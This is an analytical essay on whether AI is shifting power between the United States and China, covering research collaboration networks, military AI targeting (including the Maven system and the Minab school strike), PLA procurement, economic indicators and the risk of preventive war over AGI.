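Scientists choose research partners differently from how their governments choose coalitions. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) used nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 to track which countries' researchers wrote papers together and cited one another.

Raw totals would mostly reveal which countries publish a lot. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5% of Italy's, so the tie mattered more to Tunisia. To correct for size, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. These networks kept each country's number of partners and total collaborations the same on average, but otherwise shuffled the links. The strength of a tie is then

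z = (actual papers − expected papers) / standard deviation,

where the expected number and the standard deviation come from the random networks. They treated a tie as significant if z averaged more than 2 over the years 2017 to 2021.

By this test the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, although the two had similar numbers of international collaborations. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and the number kept rising. But it rose more slowly than expected from the two countries' output, and the shortfall grew from 2000 to 2021. Citations between them followed the same pattern.

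Gallo and colleagues then grouped the 30 countries that publish the most AI research by the direction their ties had moved since 2000.

| Change in research ties, 2000–2021 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |
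| Closer to both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands |

India, Singapore and South Korea all signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet their research ties had been shifting toward China and away from the United States. This is the study's best evidence for Easternisation. However, the table shows only the direction of change, not the strength of the ties. India still collaborated with the United States significantly more than chance would predict. Some of the groupings also depend on the method, and Australia moves closer to both China and the United States under a different version of the random networks.

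The collaboration data show that American and Chinese AI research had been growing more separate for two decades before the American controls on AI chips began. The data stop in 2021, before those controls and ChatGPT, so they can't show how either affected research ties.

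## Is AI changing the military balance between China and the United States?

AI has changed how American forces choose targets, and China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is buying tools for the same purpose. Public evidence doesn't show that either country has gained on the other as a result. The United States used AI on a large scale in its 2026 war on Iran. The PLA hasn't fought in decades, so outsiders have to judge its AI mostly from doctrine, purchasing records and displays.

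### What armed forces do with AI

Most military AI sorts information. Satellites, drones and radars produce more data than analysts can examine, so image-recognition software searches it for ships, vehicles and buildings. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) reports that armed forces also adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. In logistics, AI can forecast which parts will fail and where units will run short of supplies.

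The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the latest of its annual reports to Congress, describes Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups that used AI to scout networks and to help trick people into giving them access.

AI can also steer a drone to its target, but Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His operators still make the final decision to strike. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), which quotes him, also cites Pentagon data published in 2024 on Maven, the main American targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to less than 30% in conditions such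 as bad weather. Those figures predate today's models, but they show how much accuracy commanders were willing to give up for speed.

### Maven and the war on Iran

Palantir, an American data company, built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion contract. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. It reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

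American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. The campaign is the best evidence that either country can use AI at scale in combat. It is harder to say how much AI sped up the strikes, because that depends on how fast the same planners could have worked without it.

One of those targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, but officials who worked on it have described what went wrong.

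The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls separated the two by 2017, and American analysts noticed the changes in 2019. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that the analysts recorded the changes in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, so the database still listed the site as military. The Trump administration then demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time for checks. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and they never reviewed the site.

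People who know the system disagree about how much to blame AI, though their accounts could all be true. The officials from the inquiry listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were at fault because they had supplied the stale data. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, while retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

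The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing published so far establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. It is also unclear whether Claude had any part in ranking the site, how long anyone looked at the recommendation, and whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

Minab matters to the military balance because a military that selects targets faster also acts faster on bad records. In a war with China, the same kind of error could lead the United States to waste scarce missiles on empty buildings or decoys.

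### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives the forces modern machines, informatisation connects them through networks, and intelligentisation adds AI to analyse data and speed up decisions. The Communist Party's 2022 congress told the PLA to study the "characteristics and patterns of informationized and intelligent warfare". One of the PLA's official goals for 2027 is to develop all three stages together.

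The PLA expects to use AI to win a war through "system destruction", which means paralysing an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. Under the PLA's core operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would search data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks for weak points in the American system, and commanders would direct whichever forces could hit those points soonest.

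The PLA's concepts for intelligentised warfare are ahead of its doctrine for carrying them out. The Department of Defense judges that the PLA is still developing both the theory and the doctrine. The PLA also updates its doctrine slowly. It issued its current joint-operations outline in 2020, and the previous generation dated from 1999.

Chinese specialists have doubts as well. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These specialists saw AI as a rare chance to catch up with or surpass the United States, but many worried that the PLA was behind in developing and fielding it. The articles describe the period before ChatGPT, and officers who want a larger budget have a reason to stress how far behind the PLA is.

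### What the PLA is trying to buy

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from companies. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and left most drones and robots for later studies.

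The requests were often specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Many were for software to help commanders make decisions, partly because the PLA distrusts its own officers' judgement. The PLA also showed a persistent interest in finding American ships and submarines, including with software to recognise a submarine from its sound.

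Many requests involve "fusion", or combining data from different sensors. To see why this is valuable, suppose a sonar system picks up 10,000 objects, five of which are submarines. The software flags 90% of the submarines, but also 1% of everything else. A second, independent sensor has the same error rates, and the navy responds only when both flag the same object.

| | Submarines flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
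|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Two sensors that agree | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |

With one sensor, the navy would chase about 22 false alarms for every submarine. Most alarms would be real if a second sensor were added, but only if the two aren't set off by the same things. If the same whale sets off both, the second adds little. Similarly, Maven's many sources of data didn't help at Minab, where the record behind the target was wrong.

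Probasco and colleagues warn that the requests don't show which products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. The sample contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. Most budgets were small, and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests the projects were experiments. Other researchers can't easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

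Contract awards are better evidence, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations from the same two years. Only 338 of the organisations won more than one contract, so the PLA was trying many new suppliers. But 11 of the 15 most successful were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties, the part of Chinese industry that has historically struggled with this kind of technology.

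Public displays reveal less. A military parade in September 2025 featured underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The Department of Defense had described the AI features advertised on similar equipment at China's 2024 Zhuhai air show as either "aspirational" or modest. Unmanned systems advertised as using AI generally still needed people to pilot them remotely, program fixed targets in advance or give them extensive instructions. The Pentagon has a stake in making China look dangerous, so its low opinion of these features is more credible than an alarming one would be. But its assessment mostly covers 2024, and Chinese models have improved a great deal since.

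### Who gains more?

China's advantage is in production. It is the world's largest commercial shipbuilder, has the capacity to build many more warships, and makes drones and their parts in huge numbers. If better software helped both countries equally, this advantage would stay the same. The balance would move toward China if AI let cheap drones do the work of the expensive ships and aircraft in which the United States is stronger.

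AI might also help the PLA most where it is weakest. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the PLA's "Achilles' heel". They also expect the PLA to struggle against targets that appear unexpectedly. The software the PLA has requested is meant to fix both problems. If it worked, China would gain more than the United States, which is already good at these tasks.

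The American lead in frontier models is about six months, and its military value depends on how fast the armed forces install new models. If that takes two years, the delay is longer than the lead itself. The lead probably matters most in cyber operations, where new software can go into use quickly and where American models have done far better than Chinese ones in government tests. But Chinese hackers had already infiltrated American infrastructure by 2024, in the campaign known as Volt Typhoon. The chip shortage may also limit the PLA less than it limits Chinese companies, because Beijing can give the military priority when allocating chips.

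Both countries have trouble adopting the technology. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme and pushed for all branches of the military to adopt it by September, even though the Minab inquiry was unfinished. In the PLA, each unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues think this could slow decisions in combat. Software that recommends a strike in seconds is less useful if two people must then agree to it. Jones and colleagues also describe corruption, including fabricated maintenance records and falsified training certificates. A logistics system that relied on such records might send broken equipment to the front.

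*Peace Disease* draws on interviews with military personnel from six places, including Taiwan and India, who have dealt with the PLA directly. It looks for the PLA's weaknesses, so it can't show how they compare with American ones. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) stresses that China's military has kept advancing despite purges of its leaders.

Whether China or the United States spends more on its military depends on the measure. A Washington consultancy estimated that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024 and the United States $152 billion, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The comparison adjusts for lower Chinese prices, and critics quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) think this inflates the Chinese figure. If that figure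 were only 4% too high, China's lead would disappear. Total military spending in 2025 was $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China. None of these totals shows how much either country spent on AI, or how well it spent the money.

### Why Iran is a poor guide to a war with China

American experience in Iran is useful because crews and planners learned to work with targeting software under pressure, but Iran couldn't do much to stop the software from working. Many of the targets there were fixed installations that the United States had years to study. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives against targets that aren't camouflaged. In a war with China, Chinese ships and mobile missile launchers would move, and the PLA could jam signals, use decoys and attack satellites. Its missiles could also reach American forces 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China.

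Each side would probably attack the other's networks. System destruction is the PLA's plan for attacking those of the United States. Jones and colleagues recommend that American forces attack the PLA's networks too, mainly to confuse its command and worsen tensions between commanders and political commissars. Either attack could also cut AI systems off from their data, so a country that relied heavily on AI could lose more when its networks failed. Much would depend on how well its troops fought without the software, which analysts can't judge from procurement notices or parades.

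AI systems can also fail without warning when conditions change. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although it reported 90% confidence. The general who described the test blamed the training data. Neither military has combat data from a war between China and the United States to train its systems on.

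## Has global power moved toward China, and did AI contribute?

On most measures, China is closer to the United States in power than it was ten years ago, although at market exchange rates its economy has shrunk relative to the American one since about 2021. The latest changes are due more to American losses than to Chinese gains, and there is very little evidence connecting them with AI.

### Output, influence and reputation

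At market exchange rates, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the United States to produce $32.64 trillion in 2026, about 25% of world output, and China $21.55 trillion, about 17%, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). In 2015 the shares were roughly 24% and 15%, so both countries gained on the rest of the world. Japan lost one of the largest shares, as its output in dollars didn't grow over the decade to 2025. Japan's decline in share fits poorly with a general shift toward Asia.

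| Year | American output ($ trillion) | Chinese output ($ trillion) | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 41% |
| 2015 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 62% |
| 2020 | 21.4 | 15.1 | 71% |
| 2025 | 30.8 | 19.6 | 64% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 32.6 | 21.6 | 66% |

China's share of world output fell from a peak of 18.5% in 2021 to 16.6% in 2025 (Statistics Times, 2026). Its economy was still growing faster than America's, but American prices were rising much faster than Chinese ones, which inflated America's output in dollars. The IMF forecasts a similar pattern for 2026, with 4.5% growth and 1% inflation in China, and 2.3% growth and 3.6% inflation in the United States (SteelOrbis, *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*, 2026). Growth and inflation together come to about 5.5% for China and 6% for America, so China would slip further if the exchange rate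 stayed the same. Its output in dollars is nevertheless set to rise by almost 10%, presumably because the yuan has strengthened.

Adjusting for purchasing power removes most of this noise. On that measure, China produces $43.49 trillion in 2026 and the United States $31.82 trillion, according to Brand Spur's *China Leads Global Economy Rankings As Nigeria Emerges Africa’s Biggest Economy* (2026). China's economy is therefore 37% larger, whereas the two were about the same size in 2014.

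The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published an Asia Power Index since 2018, which combines 131 indicators of resources and influence into a score out of 100. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) reports that the American lead over China fell from 6.7 points in 2025 to 5.3 in 2026, the smallest so far. The lead shrank because the American score fell from 80.4 to 78.9. China's score was almost unchanged at 73.6, compared with 73.7 in the *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report* (Patton and Sato, 2025).

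The 2024 edition of the same index had shown the widest gap since 2018, and The Nightly's *Asia Power Index* quoted the institute's judgement that China's power was "plateauing". Diplomatic influence can change that much in two years, though economies and armies rarely do. CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026) reports that America's score for diplomatic influence dropped by six points in 2026, its steepest fall yet. Jack Sato, who co-wrote the index's 2026 report, told CNA that the American setbacks could be reversed.

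The military balance has shifted more steadily. By 2025 the American lead on the index's military measure had shrunk to two thirds of its 2017 size, mainly because China had built up its naval and air forces. The war on Iran then reduced the lead further by using up American weapons and drawing American forces to the Middle East, according to Shen (2026) in *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*. The United States still leads on six of the index's eight measures, while China leads on diplomatic influence and economic relationships.

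Public opinion has shifted furthest. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026) reports that most of the 36 countries the Pew Research Center surveyed in early 2026 view China more favourably than the United States. *New poll finds China viewed more favorably than U.S* (Mo and Yang, 2026) reports that, in the 20 countries Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median favourable rating fell from 58% to 36% for the United States and rose from 32% to 46% for China. An American lead of 26 points became a Chinese lead of 10, with 22 points of that swing due to the fall in America's rating and 14 to the rise in China's.

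Gallup asks people in more than 130 countries whether they approve of American and Chinese leadership. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports that median approval of American leadership fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, while approval of China's rose from 32% to 36%. The American fall makes up most of the change. China's 36% is only slightly above its usual level over the past two decades, and in 45% of the countries more people disapproved than approved of each power. In Southeast Asia, an annual survey requires respondents to choose between the two. In 2026, 52% chose China and 48% chose the United States, according to Malay Mail (2026). A majority had chosen the United States in 2025, and a very narrow majority had chosen China in 2024.

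These indicators disagree because they measure different things. GDP at purchasing power parity measures how much each economy produces, while GDP at market exchange rates measures how much it can buy abroad. The Lowy index also counts alliances, where the United States is much stronger. Polls measure reputation, which a president can lose in a year and which is only loosely related to power. For example, Singaporeans favour China over the United States by 39 points in the Pew survey, yet their government joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration.

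### What would show that AI was a cause?

By 2020, two years before ChatGPT, China's output had reached 71% of America's, so AI can't explain most of the rise. Since 2021, when AI began to attract enormous investment, China's output has fallen relative to America's at market exchange rates. Inflation and exchange rates explain much of that fall, so it isn't good evidence that AI favours America.

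Showing that AI shifted power toward China requires comparing how both countries developed with how they would have developed without AI. Even a large boost to Chinese growth would shift the economic balance toward China only if AI boosted American growth by less. The same test applies to military strength and influence.

Nobody has published measurements showing that AI has strengthened China's military more than the US military. Ships, aircraft and the war on Iran account for the changes in military strength that the Lowy Institute recorded.

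On influence, the usual explanations of the polls have little to do with technology. The Straits Times' *China tops US in global favourability for first time* (2026) points to American tariffs, Donald Trump's threats to annex Greenland and other territories, and the war. A better test of AI's effect would compare countries whose people took up DeepSeek early with similar countries where they didn't, and see whether opinion of China improved more in the first group. Shen describes the Lowy Institute's 2026 report as finding that Chinese AI models rival American ones, but that judgement about the models doesn't show how much diplomatic or economic weight they bring.

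### How much growth has AI produced?

AI raises output in two ways. Building a data centre counts as output as soon as the money is spent. Using AI to produce more with the same workers takes longer to raise output, but the gain lasts.

The highest estimates for the United States are based on spending. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. That category includes a lot of ordinary computing, and the calculation doesn't subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on servers from Taiwan, American output rises by only $40 million. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, took imports into account and put the contribution of AI investment to American growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

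These two figures differ mostly because they use different accounting, and Hatzius's is the better guide to national output. Heavy spending also doesn't guarantee growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) describes technology spending as strong in the last quarter of 2025, yet the American economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.5%, largely because of a government shutdown. For 2026, the IMF counts AI investment as one of several supports for American growth of 2.3%.

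Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies raise their spending on data centres from $300 billion one year to $400 billion the next, the extra $100 billion adds to growth. If they spend $400 billion again the year after, they still build data centres, but the spending adds nothing to growth.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated in late 2025 that generative AI might have raised American output per hour by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared, or at most about 0.4 percentage points a year over three years. The estimate is based on workers' own reports of time saved and assumes they used that time productively.

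There is less data for China. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2025 that generative AI would provide a boost of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points by 2030. Output in high-technology manufacturing grew by 14.3% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 4.6% for the whole economy, according to Мінфін's *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн* (2026). But this category includes medicines, aircraft and electronics, and nobody has separated out the part that depends on AI. The IMF attributed China's fast growth at the end of 2025 to exports.

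By these numbers, AI seems to have added more to growth in the United States than in China so far, but the numbers are too rough to settle the question. American AI companies also buy much of their equipment from Asian manufacturers, which raises incomes in Taiwan and South Korea. This fits the broader sense of Easternisation, a shift toward Asia as a whole, although the countries that gain are American partners.

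One attempt to model the comparison directly favours China. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated both economies with AI first as an assistant to workers and then as a producer in its own right. They found that China might catch up with the United States or partly surpass it. Much of this result comes from what they put in. AI capability in the model follows an S-shaped curve,

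s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where k is the speed of improvement and t₀ is the midpoint in years. Qian and Liu set k at 0.38 for China and 0.30 for the United States, with midpoints of five and three years. If both countries start at the same time, China's curve must overtake America's after 12.5 years, whatever the rest of the model does. They based China's speed on how quickly the internet spread there between 2001 and 2011.

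The simulation also starts with 149.5 million AI agents in China and 44.5 million in the United States. The Chinese figure is based on everyone who uses generative AI, including at home, while the American figure counts only people who use it at work. Other assumptions favour the United States, which devotes three times as large a share of its resources to AI as China does in the later versions of the model. The simulation shows which assumptions would lead to Easternisation, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

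### Does AI renew American primacy?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give the country that controlled it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States could build it first. A milder version depends only on a lasting American lead in chips and capital. Both versions require American companies to be able to keep paying for data centres, and in autumn 2026 investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off.

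On 13 October AI shares fell across Asia, and South Korea's main index lost 5.5% in a day, according to the Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, also fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. American chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

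Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, which can force them to build less. Large companies such as Google can pay for much of their construction from revenue, so the effect is felt first by companies that depend on borrowing or new investors. But the American lead is large. Private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times as high in the United States as in China, so it could halve and still be more than 11 times as high. The fall in share prices has also been modest. On 4 December the Nasdaq was still about a quarter above its level at the end of 2024.

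Past crashes have had very different effects on national power. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between 2000 and 2002, and American companies went on to dominate the internet. Japan's crash in the early 1990s left its banks with bad loans for years, and its challenge to the United States faded. One important difference is that shareholders bore most of the American losses, while Japan's losses weakened the banks that other businesses relied on. The IMF's warnings about debt therefore matter more to the American position than daily share prices. So far the fall in share prices has shown that the investment lead depends partly on confidence, but not that the lead is in danger.

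### Ageing, debt and robots

China has financial weaknesses of its own. Investment in property fell by more than 20% in the first three quarters of 2026, and consumer demand is weak. In its *World Economic League Table*, the British consultancy Cebr projects that China will not overtake the United States as the largest economy within 15 years, citing both problems. The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks China's power is peaking, partly because its population is ageing.

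Small changes in growth have a large effect on how long China would take to match US GDP at market exchange rates. If China kept growing at 4.5% a year and the United States at 2.3%, and prices and exchange rates did not change the ratio of their GDPs, it would take about 20 years. If China grew at 4%, the rate the IMF expects for 2027, it would take about 25.

Di Dongsheng, the professor who wants Beijing to spread Chinese AI abroad, thinks that automation can keep China from losing its industry as earlier manufacturing powers did. In a speech translated in Sinification's *China's AI Moment*, he describes six centuries in which the centre of world industry moved from East Asia to Europe, then America, then Japan, and back to China. Industries have usually left a country when its labour became several times more expensive than labour elsewhere, and some have already moved from China to Vietnam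 and India. Di's answer is the "dark factory", which runs around the clock with a handful of technicians. Manufacturers have less reason to move if wages are a small part of their costs.

Di is concerned with labour costs, but robots could also replace workers who retire. Labour earns about 59% of China's income in Qian and Liu's data, so by standard growth accounting, a workforce that shrank by 1% a year would cut growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year. The boost of 0.2 to 0.3 points that Goldman Sachs predicted from AI would offset a third to a half of that loss from ageing, but it would do nothing about debt.

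Cheap robots would also weaken China's advantage in factory labour, because a factory that needs few workers can be built wherever there are power, suppliers and customers, possibly in Texas. China has the suppliers but is short of customers at home, so more automated factories would probably mean more exports. Patton and Sato found that China's share of its neighbours' imports was rising while its share of their exports was falling. Gideon Rachman's account of Easternisation relied on China being a market that other countries could not do without. If China sells more and buys less, it will have less of this influence, however good its factories are.

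### Many powers, or private ones?

Some writers expect neither the United States nor China to gain much. Bego argues that governments' spending on defence and on technology they control themselves may produce a multipolar market for AI, in which neither leader dominates. Gulf News' *Asia's power map is shifting beyond a US–China contest* presents the 2025 Asia Power Index as a sign that power is spreading to more Asian states. India scored 40 points that year, reaching the index's threshold for a "major power", but China scored 73.7. Patton and Sato found that the gap in capability between India and China had widened.

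In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up in AI. If the best models still need huge amounts of computing power, energy and capital, and they begin to improve themselves, countries outside the leading two will fall further behind. Economic growth is also becoming more concentrated. In October 2026 the IMF found that 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in its April forecast, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The case for a multipolar Asia is stronger in diplomacy, where several countries that doubt Washington have built defence ties with one another instead of turning to Beijing.

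Segal also suggests that companies could gain power at the expense of all states. The American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. AI companies understand their own systems better than regulators do, and they could cut off a weaker country's access to models or computing power in a dispute over taxes.

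Strong states are harder for companies to pressure. When Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply-chain risk, even as American forces were relying on its Claude model in the war on Iran. Most of the companies Segal has in mind are American, but their growing power strengthens the United States only as far as Washington can direct them. Beijing has more control over its own AI companies, but they have less money and computing power.

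## Would a power shift driven by AI make war more likely?

AI could make war between the United States and China more likely if leaders expected it to cause a rapid, large and permanent shift in power. The destruction a nuclear war would cause is a strong deterrent, and RAND researchers who studied the danger think the probability of such a war is low. China may have more reason than the United States to fear the shift, because American companies are closer to building the most powerful systems.

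### Power transitions and the Thucydides trap

A power transition is a period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one. In the 1950s, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war is most likely when the two are close to equal in strength and the rising state is dissatisfied. He reasoned that the leading state has shaped trade rules, borders and alliances to suit itself, and that a challenger that dislikes them can contest them only once it is nearly as strong. Older theories held instead that equal strength keeps the peace, because neither side can be sure of winning.

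The start of that period is hard to date because it depends on how output is measured. By some measures China caught up with the United States years ago, without a war, and by others it is still decades from catching up.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the idea famous in *Destined for War* (2017). He called it the "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four exceptions were Spain's rise against Portugal, America's against Britain, the Soviet Union's against the United States, and Germany's against Britain and France since the 1990s.

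Critics object mainly to how Allison chose his cases. He counts Japan as a rising power that challenged the United States before 1941, although the American economy was several times larger. Joseph Nye, another Harvard political scientist, pointed out that Germany also feared Russia's growth, so the First World War was not simply a contest between Britain and a rising Germany. Allison's result also depends on whether he overlooked any peaceful transitions. If he had missed 16, the share ending in war would drop from 75% to 37.5%. And great powers fought one another so often before 1945 that the 75% figure means little unless it is compared with the rate for pairs of states whose relative power was stable.

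Both cases that arose after 1945 ended without war. Two cases can't prove much, but they fit the view that nuclear weapons made war less likely. Chinese leaders know the argument about the trap well. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping referred to it and said China and the United States could avoid the trap through dialogue and crisis management, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*.

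### Why a rising state's promises don't help

Allison's count doesn't explain why a transition would lead to war. War destroys wealth and lives, so two states should both do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asked in 1995 why they sometimes don't. One reason is that they disagree about who would win, because each has military secrets and an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, which is that a rising state may sincerely promise to stay moderate, but nothing can hold it to the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when both sides know everything about each other.

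Suppose countries A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes the prize in that period and all later ones, and the war costs each side 1. A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 0.4 chance in any later period.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and B can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave A 7 and B 3, but B can't commit to it. Without a war, A can get at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. After that, B could expect 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 4.4 from a war, so it won't accept less than 4.4 of the nine remaining prizes. That leaves at most 4.6 for A, or 5.6 in total. A attacks because this is less than the 6 it can expect from fighting now.

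The result changes with the speed of the shift and the cost of war.

| A's chance of winning (0.7 at first) | Cost of war to each side | A's gain from fighting now | The most A can gain from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.4 in period two | 1 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Falls to 0.4 in period two | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Falls evenly, reaching 0.4 in period ten | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Falls to 0 in period two | 1 | 6 | 2 |
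| Falls to 0 in period two | 20 | −13 | 10 |

When peace could give A more than war, a deal is possible, though not guaranteed. A slow decline leaves room for a deal because B's demands grow only a little each period. A sudden collapse makes war far more attractive, and some writers imagine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, causing such a collapse. The last row resembles a nuclear war, where A would do better to give up all ten prizes than to fight.

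In reality, leaders would also have to guess whether the shift was coming. If war costs 1 and A's chance of winning will either stay at 0.7 or fall to 0, A is sure to gain by attacking only if it thinks the fall is more than about 37% likely. The example also assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, but a country can rebuild a data centre, so attacking one might delay the shift by only a year or two.

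### Who would fear falling behind?

In the usual story, the United States is the leading power that might attack before China grows too strong. AI may reverse these roles. American developers are ahead in both models and computing power, so if anyone soon builds a system that transforms military power, it will probably be an American company. China would then face a sudden loss of relative power. It might also fear decline for economic reasons, if Michael Beckley is right that its power is peaking.

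*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines three scenarios for preventive war, which is war begun by a state that expects to be weaker later. They found that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

This finding puts the United States back in the role of A. A country that had just built AGI would be at the height of its power and would know that rivals were close behind. With China about six months behind, an American monopoly might not last long. The country with AGI would also have proof that the technology worked, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack based on a forecast.

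*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, lists the four variables in a later version of the RAND study: the nature of the expected power shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as earlier technologies did, a state that is behind has time to catch up.

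Clark sees a dilemma in this, because advisers who convince a government that AGI will transform the world may also convince it that a rival's AGI is worth going to war over. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which reproduces the English abstract of another RAND study, says that uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure to attack, but could also make leaders unwilling to take a big risk over a danger they can't measure.

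China's leaders don't currently seem to hold the most dangerous beliefs. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But the paper also expects China to watch American developers closely and probably to get inside information about their progress, so these doubts could fade quickly.

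China may also have a better option than attacking. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that Beijing might let the United States build AGI first, copy it, and try to put it to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research China hoped to steal. That strategy would fit China's record of following close behind the United States in AI and its emphasis on adoption.

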